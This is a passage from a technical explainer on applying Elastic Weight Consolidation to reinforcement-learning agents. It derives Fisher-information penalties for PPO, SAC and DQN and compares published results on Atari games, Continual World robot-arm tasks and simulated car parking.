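Suppose an agent makes $N$ updates $d_1,\dots,d_N$, each with a KL divergence of $\delta$, and suppose for simplicity that $F$ stays constant. The quadratic formula gives the divergence between the first policy and the last as

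$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)^{\!\top} F\,\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)=N\delta+\sum_{i<j}d_i^\top F\,d_j .$$

If the directions of the updates are unrelated, the products in the last sum average to zero and the total is $N\delta$. For 100 updates of 0.01 nats each, that is 1 nat. If all the updates point the same way, each product equals $2\delta$ and the total is $N^2\delta$, or 100 nats. The quadratic approximation fails long before the total gets that high. In the two-action policy, 100 steps of 0.28 from $p=0.5$ give a true divergence of about 13 nats, and the probability of one action is then close to zero. Real training falls between the two cases, but the updates are unlikely to cancel because learning a new task requires a consistent direction.

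TRPO recomputes $F$ after each update. For the two-action policy, each update at the limit changes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ by about $\sqrt{2\delta}$, or 0.14 for $\delta=0.01$. Undoing a skill by lowering $p$ from 0.99 to 0.5 changes this quantity by 1.37, which takes about ten updates. Lowering $p$ to 0.01 takes about ten more. The robot experiments in the TRPO paper ran for 200 updates.

This count assumes that the agent still visits the states in question. The limit does not directly restrict how the policy changes in other states. In the apple task from the first section, suppose that an agent trained on phase 2 walks left with a probability of 0.99, and that $c$ is small, so the agent does almost the same in phase 1. TRPO would need about ten updates in phase 1 to make the agent equally likely to walk left or right. By then, the agent would also be almost equally likely to walk left or right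 in phase 2, even though every update stayed within the limit.

Because EWC's anchor stays fixed, its penalty after 100 equal steps in one direction is 10,000 times what it was after the first step, and the pull back towards the anchor is 100 times as strong. A trust region still guards against a single bad update wrecking the current policy, a risk EWC does not address. The two are compatible, and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies EWC in agents that learn on-policy. Language-model training often combines them in a different form, with PPO's clipping around the latest policy and a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model.

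## Adding the penalty to a reinforcement-learning agent

Coursey and colleagues add EWC's penalty to PPO and test the combination, PPO+EWC, on simulated robots that lose and regain legs and on a robot arm that moves from one task to the next. The penalty takes only a few extra lines of code, but adding it requires choices that are easier in supervised learning or don't arise there.

### PPO with EWC, step by step

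The agent goes through these steps for each task $k$.

1. Train on the task with PPO. On the first task there is no penalty.
2. At the end of the task, store a copy of the policy's weights, $\theta^*_k$, as the anchor.
3. Run the policy with these weights on the same task and record $N$ pairs of states and actions.
4. For each pair, compute the score at the anchor and square each of its entries. The averages of these squares are the importance values $F_{k,i}$.
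5. Start the next task, with a penalty in the actor's loss for every finished task.

While the agent trains on task $k$, the actor's loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{actor}}(\theta)=-L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)-c\,\mathcal H(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j<k}\sum_i F_{j,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{j,i})^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the policy's average entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for continuing to explore. The critic has its own weights and loss, with no penalty. Since the actions in step 3 are sampled from the policy itself, step 4 gives a sampling estimate of the true Fisher.

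Once a sample's probability ratio has moved far enough, clipping removes that sample's PPO gradient, but the penalty's gradient remains. Coursey and colleagues' agents make about 35 passes over each batch, so in the later passes the penalty may pull the weights towards their old values with little opposition until the ratios fall back inside the clipping range. A penalty strength that suits an agent with three passes per batch could therefore be too strong for one with 35.

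The penalties also add up. In two of the three benchmarks, the robot goes through eight stretches of training: intact, back legs missing, intact, front legs missing, and so on. If every stretch adds a penalty, as in the published algorithm, the last stretch begins with seven, including three for the intact robot. But Coursey and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by an automatic search that covered only the intact robot and the first new condition, when a single penalty was active. If the Fishers are of similar size, the combined penalty in the last stretch has seven times the curvature of the one in the search. Coursey and colleagues remark that the growing penalty makes it hard to balance the agent's objectives. They kept one penalty per task because their sequences were too short for memory to be a problem, but online EWC with a decay factor would have limited the total curvature as well as saving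 memory.

### Whose states to sample, and when

The penalty protects the policy's behaviour only in the states averaged over in step 4. Coursey and colleagues use the final episode of training, which is already available and shows the states that the finished skill passes through. But a single episode can be a narrow sample. In the robot-arm tasks, an episode has 500 steps and the objects' starting positions are randomised only at the beginning, so the Fisher reflects how the arm handles one arrangement of the table. Van de Ven's image classifiers needed only 500 inputs, but those images were independent, while consecutive steps of an episode are nearly identical. Fifty steps from each of ten episodes would probably be a better sample than 500 steps from one.

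An off-policy agent can draw the states from its replay buffer instead. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks and trained SAC agents on them in sequence, estimating each Fisher from 2,560 states in the buffer. The buffer starts each task empty and can hold all of the task's million steps, so the sample is drawn from the whole task, including the 10,000 random actions at the start. This protects behaviour in states that a trained policy rarely visits but may need to recover from after a mistake. It also uses part of the network's capacity on states that only a policy early in training reaches.

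Wołczyk and colleagues take only the states from the buffer and use a formula to average over the current policy's actions, so outdated actions in the buffer cannot distort the estimate. They also set a minimum importance value of $10^{-5}$, so the penalty applies to every weight. The noise experiment on Breakout supports such a minimum, because weights with an estimated importance of zero turned out to matter.

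The scores depend on the weights, so the agent has to compute the Fisher at the anchor, when a task ends. If tasks return, the agent can recompute it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this at every switch between Atari games, which keeps the estimate up to date for a game the agent has since learned to play better. They also applied no penalty for a game until the agent had seen 20 million frames of it. An earlier penalty would have tied the network to weights that played the game poorly.

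### When nobody announces a new task

Steps 2 to 5 depend on knowing when a task ends. Coursey and colleagues give the agent this information, and so does *Continual World*. This is reasonable in an experiment about forgetting, since a poor change detector would make the results harder to interpret, but a robot in real use gets no such signal.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues let their Atari agent infer the game from the screen. The agent keeps a pool of simple statistical models that each assign probabilities to the pixel values of a shrunken image. The model that best predicts the recent frames determines the current task label. One model is always untrained, and if it predicts the frames better than the others, the agent registers a new game and adds another untrained model. Giving the agent the true labels instead improved its score only modestly. However, Atari games look very different from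 each other, whereas the observation in *Continual World* consists of 12 coordinates for the gripper, the objects and the goal, and does not reveal which task the arm should do.

If the environment drifts gradually, there is no task boundary to detect. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained simulated robots whose body mass followed a noisy wave. They used online EWC and updated the Fisher information every 10,000 steps, the length of one episode, regardless of changes in the environment. EWC did better than methods that reset part of the network to keep it adaptable, but worse than synaptic consolidation, which uses a chain of copies of the network's weights, each updated more slowly than the last.

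On a fixed schedule, online EWC moves the anchor to the newest weights every 10,000 steps, or 200 times in two million steps of training. The penalty then limits how far the weights travel in each interval, much as a trust region would, and only the accumulated Fisher carries information about earlier intervals. With a decay factor of 0.95, the value Schwarz and colleagues used for their alphabets, an old Fisher's contribution would halve in about 14 updates, or 140,000 steps. Conditions that return after a longer interval would get little protection.

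### Separate output layers

The tasks can all share one output layer (usually called a head), or each can have its own. With separate heads, training on task B doesn't change task A's head, so that head stays at its anchor without a penalty and EWC only has to protect the layers below it. However, the agent must know which task it is doing in order to select the right head.

*Continual World* uses a separate head for each task, which worked better there than a single head with the task's number as an extra input. The network needs some way to distinguish tasks in that benchmark, because the same 12 coordinates may require different actions in different tasks. Coursey and colleagues use one policy for every condition of their damaged robots, so the same weights must produce both the normal gait and a sensible gait for a robot with missing legs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent falls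 between these two approaches. It has a single output layer for all 18 actions, but every unit in the network has its own bias and multiplier for each game. These few extra numbers let the network adjust its responses to a game while the much larger weight matrices stay shared.

Separate heads also affect how much an agent gains from earlier tasks. A follow-up study, *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022), trained SAC on 100 pairs of tasks and measured forward transfer, which is zero if the second task takes as long to learn as it would from scratch and at most 1. When the agent carried over only its actor, forward transfer was 0.12 with a shared head and 0.06 with a new one. When it carried over only its critic, a new head did better, with 0.20 against 0.15 for a shared one. One plausible reason is that similar arm movements suit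 many tasks, whereas the rewards the critic predicts differ from task to task. When the agent carried over both networks, with a new head for the critic, the choice of head for the actor made almost no difference (0.29 against 0.27).

### The Fisher of a Gaussian policy

Robot controllers usually draw their actions from a Gaussian. For an action with a single component, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each state, and the log-probability of an action $a$ is

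$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=-\log\sigma-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Write $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$ for the distance of the action from the mean in standard deviations. Differentiating with respect to weight $i$ gives the score

$$\frac{z}{\sigma}\,\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\theta_i}+(z^2-1)\,\frac{\partial\log\sigma}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The Fisher is the average of the square. Since $z$ has a standard normal distribution, $z^2$ averages to 1, $(z^2-1)^2$ averages to 2, and the cross term $z(z^2-1)$ averages to 0. What remains is

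$$F_i=\mathbb E_s\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2+2\Big(\frac{\partial\log\sigma}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2\right].$$

If the action has several independent components, their contributions add up. *Continual World* obtains the same result from the curvature of the KL divergence. SAC usually squashes the sampled action into a fixed range, but the formula still holds because a fixed, reversible transformation leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

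The formula gives the exact average over actions, but sampling actions would work almost as well. With 500 sampled actions, the relative error is about 6% for the mean terms and 17% for the standard-deviation terms if every state contributes equally. The choice of states probably causes more error.

The factor $1/\sigma^2$ has a large effect on the size of the penalty. SAC can adjust its entropy bonus during training so that the average standard deviation reaches a target, and Wołczyk and colleagues tried targets of 0.03, 0.089 and 0.3 before settling on 0.089. The formula multiplies the squared gradients of the mean by about 1,111 at a standard deviation of 0.03, 126 at 0.089 and 11 at 0.3. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty on the mean is therefore about eleven times as strong at 0.089 as at 0.3. The standard-deviation terms have no such factor, so a smaller standard deviation also shifts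 protection towards the weights that determine the mean.

With discrete actions, by contrast, the Fisher information shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, as it does for the two-action policy. Liu and Chang's criticism that EWC barely protects well-learned examples therefore applies to classifiers and to game-playing policies with discrete actions, but not to a continuous-action robot controller whose action distribution has narrowed.

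A policy with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma$ gets more protection, but the task doesn't always need it. Suppose training on a new task shifts the mean of an old action by 0.1. The KL divergence is $0.1^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.63 nats for $\sigma=0.089$ and 0.06 nats for $\sigma=0.3$, although the arm misses its old position by the same distance on average in both cases. That error might reduce reward when the task is threading a needle but not when it is pushing a drawer shut. $\sigma$ reflects this difference only to the extent that training made the policy more precise where precision increased reward. It reflects even less of the difference in SAC, whose entropy target holds the average $\sigma$ at the same value for every task. PPO has no such target, so a task that ends with $\sigma=0.1$ gets nine times the protection of one that ends with $\sigma=0.3$, unless the agent normalizes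 each task's Fisher information first.

### Q-networks have no natural likelihood

The Fisher information requires a model that outputs probabilities, but a DQN outputs estimated values. Its training loss is the squared difference between the estimate $Q(s,a)$ and a target $y$, which combines the reward just received with the network's own estimate for the next state. Applying EWC therefore requires adding a probability model to the algorithm.

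An obvious choice is to treat the target as a draw from a Gaussian with mean $Q(s,a)$ and fixed variance $v$. The squared error is then a negative log-probability up to scale, and the Fisher is the average of $(\partial Q/\partial\theta_i)^2/v$. DQN does not determine $v$, but $v$ only rescales the penalty, so $\lambda$ can absorb it. The scale of the rewards is harder to remove. If one game's rewards are ten times larger than another's, and the network represents this with last-layer weights that are ten times larger, the Fisher values in the earlier layers grow a hundredfold. Kirkpatrick and colleagues clip each reward to 1, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because games also differ in how often they give rewards. Under the Gaussian model, the penalty also discourages raising all the values in a state by the same amount, although that would not change the agent's choice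 of action.

One could instead turn the values into action probabilities with a softmax and use the Fisher of the resulting policy. This policy stays the same when every action's value shifts by the same amount, but it also has a free parameter, the temperature, which sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. The simplest option is to square the gradients of the training loss. This gives $(y-Q)^2(\partial Q/\partial\theta_i)^2$ up to a constant, so the importance of a state shrinks as the network learns to predict its value. The empirical Fisher has the same weakness. Chua and colleagues compute their Fisher "by squaring the gradients of the parameters", which most likely means this version.

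In the original Atari paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the number of mini-batches and the penalty strength, but not the probability model for the Q-network or the output whose gradient they square. The buffer size is also uncertain, because the text gives 500,000 steps and the table of settings gives 50,000. Their result shows that some diagonal importance measure helped a DQN retain several games, but the description is not detailed enough to reproduce that measure.

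### Whether to penalize the critic

A DQN's value network also chooses the actions, so it has to retain what it learned on old tasks. In PPO and SAC, only the actor chooses actions, and the critic has to estimate their value only for the current task. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore left the critic without a penalty in their main experiments. When they applied EWC to the critic, assuming a variance of 1, performance was far worse at the penalty strengths they reported.

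In the follow-up, Wołczyk and colleagues measured the effect in more detail by fixing the actor's penalty at a good value, varying the critic's, and training on ten tasks in a row.

| Strength of the critic's penalty | Average success rate | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
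| 1 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| 100 | 0.12 | −1.45 |

No penalty strength worked better than leaving the critic unpenalized, and the strengths that did little harm were probably too weak to preserve anything. The negative forward transfer means that agents with a penalized critic learned new tasks more slowly than agents starting from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the critic's training method is very sensitive to bias. The critic's targets contain its own predictions, so an error the penalty causes in one state spreads to the targets for other states, and from there to the actor.

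The critic's penalty strength of 0.001, which already does damage, can't be compared directly with the actor's 10,000 because the two numbers have different units. The critic's Fisher depends on the scale of the rewards and on the arbitrary variance of 1. With a uniform penalty, in which every importance value is 1, a strength of 1 on the critic lowered the success rate only from 0.53 to 0.49. This suggests that many of the critic's Fisher values are far larger than 1.

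Leaving the critic unpenalized can be a problem when tasks recur. A critic that has forgotten a task must relearn its values, and until then its poor estimates misguide updates to an actor that can still perform the task. Wołczyk and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call letting the critic forget controversial. The sweep in the table doesn't test the objection, because none of its ten tasks repeats. The longer version of the benchmark runs through the same ten tasks twice, and every method had lower forward transfer on the second pass. Forgetting in the critic is one possible reason, but the agents also started each repeated task with a new head and an empty buffer, so the result doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

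The critic does hold knowledge that helps on later tasks. In the experiments on pairs of tasks, carrying over only the critic gave a forward transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for carrying over only the actor. But when Wołczyk and colleagues froze the carried-over critic except for its head, forward transfer dropped to −1.29 and was negative for all 100 pairs. The old weights are therefore useful for initializing the critic but harmful as a constraint on it. If tasks are likely to return, an agent could store a copy of the critic at the end of each task and reload it later, though the memory needed would grow with the number of tasks.

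Chua and colleagues penalized a critic by applying EWC to the value estimates of TD3, one of their agents. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm whose actor outputs a single action instead of a distribution. EWC did better than resetting parts of the network, but this is weak evidence for penalizing a critic, since the resets generally failed to improve on plain TD3. Their setting is also easier for a penalized critic, because the robot's goal never changes and its mass keeps returning to earlier values, so old value estimates stay roughly right.

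In some PPO implementations, the actor and critic share their lower layers, so a penalty on the actor also constrains the critic. To leave the critic unconstrained, the agent needs separate actor and critic networks.

### Why published penalty strengths cannot be copied

With the factor of one half, the EWC penalty equals $\lambda$ times the estimated KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, averaged over the old states. So $\lambda$ is the increase in task loss that offsets a one-nat decrease in this divergence, and its appropriate value depends on the units of the loss. SAC's actor loss is in units of predicted reward, so if all rewards are multiplied by ten, $\lambda$ must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same balance. PPO implementations usually rescale the advantages to a standard size, which removes the dependence on reward scale. This interpretation of $\lambda$ doesn't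 carry over to a Q-network, because the penalty there is not measured in nats.

The published values differ in nearly every respect that matters.

| Source | Penalized network | $\lambda$ | Factor ½ | Basis of the Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues | DQN | 400 | Yes | 100 mini-batches from the buffer, probability model not stated |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | SAC actor | 10,000 | No | 2,560 states from the buffer, exact average over actions |
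| Coursey and colleagues | PPO actor | 12.9 and 11.2 | Yes | Final episode, sampled actions |
| Chua and colleagues | Q-values of DQN and TD3 | 25 | Yes | Squared gradients, every 10,000 steps |

The same penalty can require very different values of $\lambda$ in different agents. The SAC agent uses $\lambda=10{,}000$ with a standard deviation of 0.089. For a weight that affects only the mean, an agent with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the factor of one half would need a $\lambda$ of about 227,000 to apply the same penalty. Copying the 10,000 would make the penalty 23 times too weak. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so when the penalty dominates the gradient, doubling $\lambda$ hardly changes the steps.

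The search for $\lambda$ therefore has to start over for each agent and cover several orders of magnitude. Wołczyk and colleagues tried every power of ten from 0.01 to 100,000. Chua and colleagues tried five values between 12 and 175, a range they took from Schwarz and colleagues' work with a different agent. That range spans a factor of 15, little more than the effect of changing one standard deviation. Their best value, 25, was inside the range, so the narrow search may not have hurt their results much.

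What the search optimizes also matters. *Continual World* picked the value with the best final success rate over the entire sequence. This accounts for the accumulation of penalties but requires running all the tasks in advance, which an agent that meets its tasks one at a time cannot do. Coursey and colleagues' search on the first two conditions is closer to what such an agent could do, but its weakness is the sevenfold stiffening described above.

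Rescaling the importance values to an average of 1, as Wiest does, would remove the effects of the standard deviation and the assumed variance. But it would also remove any real difference in how sensitive the tasks are to weight changes, and it wouldn't change the units of the task loss.

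## Results on sequences of games and robot tasks

Researchers usually test EWC in reinforcement learning by training one agent on several tasks in a row and then measuring its performance on all of them. Experiments from 2016 to 2022 mostly found that EWC preserves old skills well but makes new ones harder to learn. In a 2026 study of car parking, EWC hardly preserved the old skills at all.

### Four measures

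Suppose an agent trains on $N$ tasks in turn, for $\Delta$ steps each, and let $p_i(t)$ be its success rate on task $i$ after $t$ steps in total. Training ends at step $T=N\Delta$. Average performance is the mean success rate over all tasks at the end:

$$P=\frac1N\sum_i p_i(T).$$

Forgetting is the average drop between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big(p_i(i\Delta)-p_i(T)\big).$$

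Adding average forgetting to the final average success rate gives the average success rate just after training on each task, which measures how much the agent initially learned. This helps because an agent that never learned the tasks would also show no forgetting.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks speed up or slow down learning on a later one. Let $A_i$ be the agent's average success rate during its training on task $i$, and $B_i$ the same average for an agent that learns task $i$ from scratch. Then

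$$\mathrm{FT}_i=\frac{A_i-B_i}{1-B_i}.$$

If an agent trained from scratch averages 0.6 and the experienced agent averages 0.8, forward transfer is 0.5. Forward transfer cannot exceed 1, but it can fall well below −1. For example, an agent that fails throughout an easy task with $B_i=0.75$ scores −3.

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. The usual formula averages $p_i(T)-p_i(i\Delta)$ over every task except the last, so it is essentially forgetting with the sign reversed. Wołczyk and colleagues count only improvements, so their backward transfer can't be negative. For EWC it was 0.04, no more than the random variation between tests.

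Some papers use "forward transfer" to mean the success rate on a task before any training on it, compared with that of an untrained network. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns against confusing such variants with the measure based on training curves. The difference matters for EWC because a penalty can slow learning on a new task without changing how well the agent performs before training on that task.

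### Atari games, 2016 to 2019

In the original EWC paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, drawn from a pool of 19 that an ordinary DQN can learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. They used ten such sets and four random seeds per set. The agent played the games in random order and returned to each several times. At regular intervals, the researchers tested it on all ten games without training it. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, with scores capped at 1, so the maximum total was 10.

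Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, but its total fell short of what ten separate DQNs would have reached. The cap at human level makes retention look somewhat better than it was, because an agent that had played a game at three times human level could lose two thirds of its score on that game without lowering the total.

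Besides the penalty, the agent had several other aids: the task recogniser described in the previous section, a separate replay buffer for every game it recognised, and separate biases and multipliers for each game. Its network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, and the penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames of play. Kirkpatrick and colleagues varied only one of these aids, replacing the recogniser's guesses with the true labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty would have done without the others. The schedule also helped, because it returned to earlier games. The totals with and without EWC began to diverge only when protected games came round again, so we can learn little from the experiment about a skill that the agent learns once and never practises again.

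Two years later, Schwarz and colleagues used six Atari games and an actor-critic agent to measure how much the penalty hinders learning a new game. The table gives the agent's score on a new game after different numbers of earlier games, as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on that game alone.

| Earlier games | No protection | EWC | Online EWC | Progress & Compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
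| 1 | 117 | 55 | 53 | 127 |
| 2 | 125 | 53 | 53 | 129 |
| 3 | 117 | 53 | 49 | 125 |
| 4 | 105 | 50 | 50 | 129 |
| 5 | 98 | 54 | 57 | 128 |

Both versions of EWC roughly halved the score on the new game. The score was 55% after one earlier game and 54% after five, so a single penalty was apparently enough to cause the drop. This doesn't fit well with Schwarz and colleagues' explanation that the penalties accumulate, since the score should then fall as the number of earlier games grows. One possible reason for the drop is that the policy and the value estimate shared every layer but the last, so a penalty meant for the policy also limited learning of the value estimate. Another is that the penalty was too strong.

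How much EWC slows the learning of a new task also depends on how similar the tasks are. In a second experiment, an agent using online EWC learned to navigate seven 3D mazes and then an eighth. It learned the last maze faster than an agent starting from scratch, but more slowly than an agent with no protection.

Progress & Compress, the method in the last column, avoids this problem by using two networks. The active column learns the new game without any penalty. It can use features from the second network, the knowledge base, whose weights stay fixed during this phase. The knowledge base is then trained to imitate the active column's policy, while online EWC penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier games. The penalty therefore doesn't interfere with reinforcement learning and competes only with the imitation loss. The scale of that loss doesn't depend on the game's rewards,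 which should make it easier to find one penalty strength that suits every game. The agent visited each of the six games five times, for 50 million frames per visit. Progress & Compress did clearly better than the other methods on several games and about as well or slightly worse on the rest.

Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019) found a milder drawback in a smaller experiment, reported in *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on two shooting games at once, Space Invaders and Demon Attack, and then on a third, Phoenix. Each game had its own output layers, and the penalty covered only the shared layers. The agent scored 534 in Space Invaders before it trained on Phoenix.

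| Penalty strength | Space Invaders after Phoenix | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8,587 |
| 50 | 548 | 5,791 |
| 100 | 439 | 6,243 |

EWC kept most or all of the old skill but lowered the score in the new game by about 30%. Of the two settings of $\lambda$, the stronger penalty went with more forgetting and better learning, the opposite of the expected effect. Each row comes from a single run, so this reversal is most likely chance, and the 30% figure is only a rough estimate.

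### Continual World, 2021

*Continual World* let researchers compare EWC with other methods on equal terms. Its main sequence has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering, closing a tap and unplugging a peg. The agent goes through the sequence twice, with a million steps per task. Wołczyk and colleagues ran every method with 20 random seeds. The first column of the table is the sum of final success and forgetting.

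| Method | Success just after training | Forgetting | Final success | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (fine-tuning) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

After each task, PackNet picks the weights that matter most for it (5% of the network in this sequence), retrains them briefly and freezes them permanently. Later tasks use the remaining weights, and the agent has to know which task it is doing so that it can select the right weights.

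EWC and a uniform penalty both almost eliminated forgetting, but the Fisher weighting in EWC let the agent learn new tasks better. Success just after training was 0.62 with EWC and 0.45 with the uniform penalty. The earlier two-weight example showed the same advantage. The agent trained with EWC still learned less than one without protection against forgetting. At the end, success with EWC was 0.20 lower than with PackNet, with 0.02 of the gap due to forgetting and 0.18 due to poorer learning.

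PackNet probably does better because it leaves its unfrozen weights completely free, whereas EWC restrains every weight a little. But PackNet reserves a fixed share of the network for each task, which requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. At 5% per task, the network is full after 20 tasks.

EWC's score of 0.60 is respectable for an agent that sees the tasks one after another, since training on all ten at the same time gave 0.51, or 0.65 with rewards rescaled to a common size. In their 2022 follow-up, Wołczyk and colleagues reached 0.87, with a forward transfer of 0.54, by having the agent imitate its old behaviour and reuse its old policies for exploration.

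#### Where EWC forgot and where it learned slowly

The averages for EWC hide two outliers. Forgetting was 0.38 on the first task, hammering, and no more than 0.09 on any other task. The first task therefore accounts for nearly all of the average of 0.02. Hammering showed no forgetting when it was repeated as the eleventh task, so the earlier forgetting seems to be due to its position in the sequence. Wołczyk and colleagues used Huszár's single penalty, whose anchor moves after every task. Only one Fisher matrix held the weights in place while the agent learned the second task, and after that nothing pulled them back towards the first solution. Schwarz and colleagues had warned of this weakness.

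The other outlier is a task in which the arm pushes an object to a target, where EWC's forward transfer was −0.81 on the first pass and −1.83 on the second. Without this task, the average over the sequence would be about −0.06 instead of −0.19 (this average comes from the task-by-task results and differs slightly from the one in the table). An agent starting from scratch learns to push quickly, and on such tasks the lopsided scale turns a delay into a large negative number. EWC therefore typically slowed learning less than one would infer from the average.

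EWC learned more slowly on the second pass. Its forward transfer averaged 0.02 over the first ten tasks and −0.39 over the second ten, even though the second ten repeated the first and the agent could still do them. The unprotected agent's forward transfer also fell, from 0.32 to 0.08, so the penalty can't be the only cause. Other possible causes are forgetting in the critic and the emptied buffer, as described in the previous section. EWC's decline was larger by 0.17, and the growing stiffness of the penalty is a plausible explanation for the difference.

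#### Remembering a task without benefiting from it

Wołczyk and colleagues tested one argument for preventing forgetting, that old skills should help with new tasks. They used eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, chosen so that A helps with C far more than B does. Training on A and then C gave an average forward transfer of 0.57 on C. With B in between, an agent without protection against forgetting still reached 0.40, and learned C faster than agents using PackNet (0.19) or EWC (0.08). Training on B and then C, without A, gave 0.06, so the EWC agent gained almost nothing from having learned A.

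This result shows a drawback of EWC. Its penalty preserves a skill by keeping certain weights near their old values, which makes it harder to learn from that skill by using those weights as a starting point and then changing them. PackNet has a similar problem with its frozen weights, which suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to the use of Fisher information.

#### Other orders and longer sequences

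EWC's results depend heavily on the order of the tasks. On the ten-task sequence, it reached a final success rate of 0.66 in the standard order, but only 0.46 and 0.48 in two random orders with the same settings. PackNet's rate fell less, from 0.87 in the standard order to 0.82 and 0.84 in the random ones. Forgetting stayed at 0.05 or less in all three orders, so EWC's lower scores came from tasks it never learned properly. Over 20 random orders, EWC averaged 0.53 and PackNet 0.72. On a longer sequence of 30 different tasks, the success rates were 0.44 for EWC, 0.70 for PackNet and 0.04 without protection against forgetting.

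### Parking a car, 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments start with PPO on a seemingly easy problem. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in four kinds of space, one after the other: perpendicular, diagonal at 25 degrees, diagonal at 50 degrees, and parallel. Only the angle of the spaces changed between tasks, and each task lasted 500,000 steps. They tuned PPO's settings and designed the reward using only perpendicular parking, because an agent in real use wouldn't know its later tasks in advance.

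Agents trained with PPO alone forgot each task almost as soon as the next one began, and adding online EWC hardly helped. The table gives backward transfer for every tested combination of the penalty strength $\lambda$ and the decay factor $\gamma$, which sets how much of the old Fisher information is kept at each new task.

| $\lambda$ | $\gamma$ | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No EWC | | −0.904 |
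| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.813 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −0.820 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.764 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.773 |

At its best, EWC removed about 15% of the forgetting. This may overstate the effect, because the figures have no error margins and PPO's learning curves are averages of only five runs. Oddly, there was slightly less forgetting with $\gamma=0.1$ than with $\gamma=0.9$. There should have been more, because with $\gamma=0.1$ the first task's Fisher information has shrunk to 1% of its original size by the time the agent learns parallel parking.

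When Nolle and colleagues picked one of the four tasks at random for every episode, the agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on it alone. So one set of weights can suit all four tasks, but PPO with EWC failed to find it. The same group's earlier *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reported that EWC reduced but did not stop forgetting in parking tasks, and that tuning made little difference. It also points out that many claims of success come from simple image tasks such as permuted digits, and that studies covering both image tasks and reinforcement learning tend to find more forgetting in reinforcement learning.

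SAC did better than PPO without any special protection against forgetting. It kept its skill at perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million, well into the third task, after which the skill faded. Its replay buffer holds a million steps, so half of the data from the first task was still there at step 1.25 million. A bigger buffer doesn't always help, however. In *Continual World*, a SAC agent that kept all its past experience had a final success rate of only 0.12. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute this to the critic, because replaying old tasks forces it to remember them as well. The parking tasks all use the same reward formula, which may be why a single critic could handle several of them.

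### Why EWC worked in one study and barely in the other

Forgetting with EWC was 0.02 on the robot arm and at least 0.76 in the parking tasks. No experiment has tested the differences between the two studies one at a time, so the explanation here for the gap is inferred from the published figures.

The most likely cause is that the penalty in the parking study was too weak. Wołczyk and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100,000, a range of ten million to one, while Nolle and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 10, a range of twenty to one. The values aren't comparable between agents, as the previous section explained, but the parking results also show that there was room for a stronger penalty. At $\lambda=10$, backward transfer was −0.82. An agent can only lose a skill it has acquired, so success just after training must have averaged at least 0.82 over the first three tasks.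 The agent learned the first task without a penalty. Even if it learned that task perfectly, it must have averaged at least 0.73 on the next two, with the penalty in force, so the strongest penalty they tried was still far from preventing new learning.

Nolle and colleagues interpret their results differently, suggesting that stronger penalties make new tasks harder to learn. They cite other researchers who found no setting that prevents forgetting without blocking new learning, and point to a fall in forward transfer from 0.062 to 0.031 as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10. But they measure forward transfer as the success rate before training on a task, so it doesn't show how well the agent learned afterwards. Running the same tasks with $\lambda$ at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would be an easy way to find out which interpretation is right.

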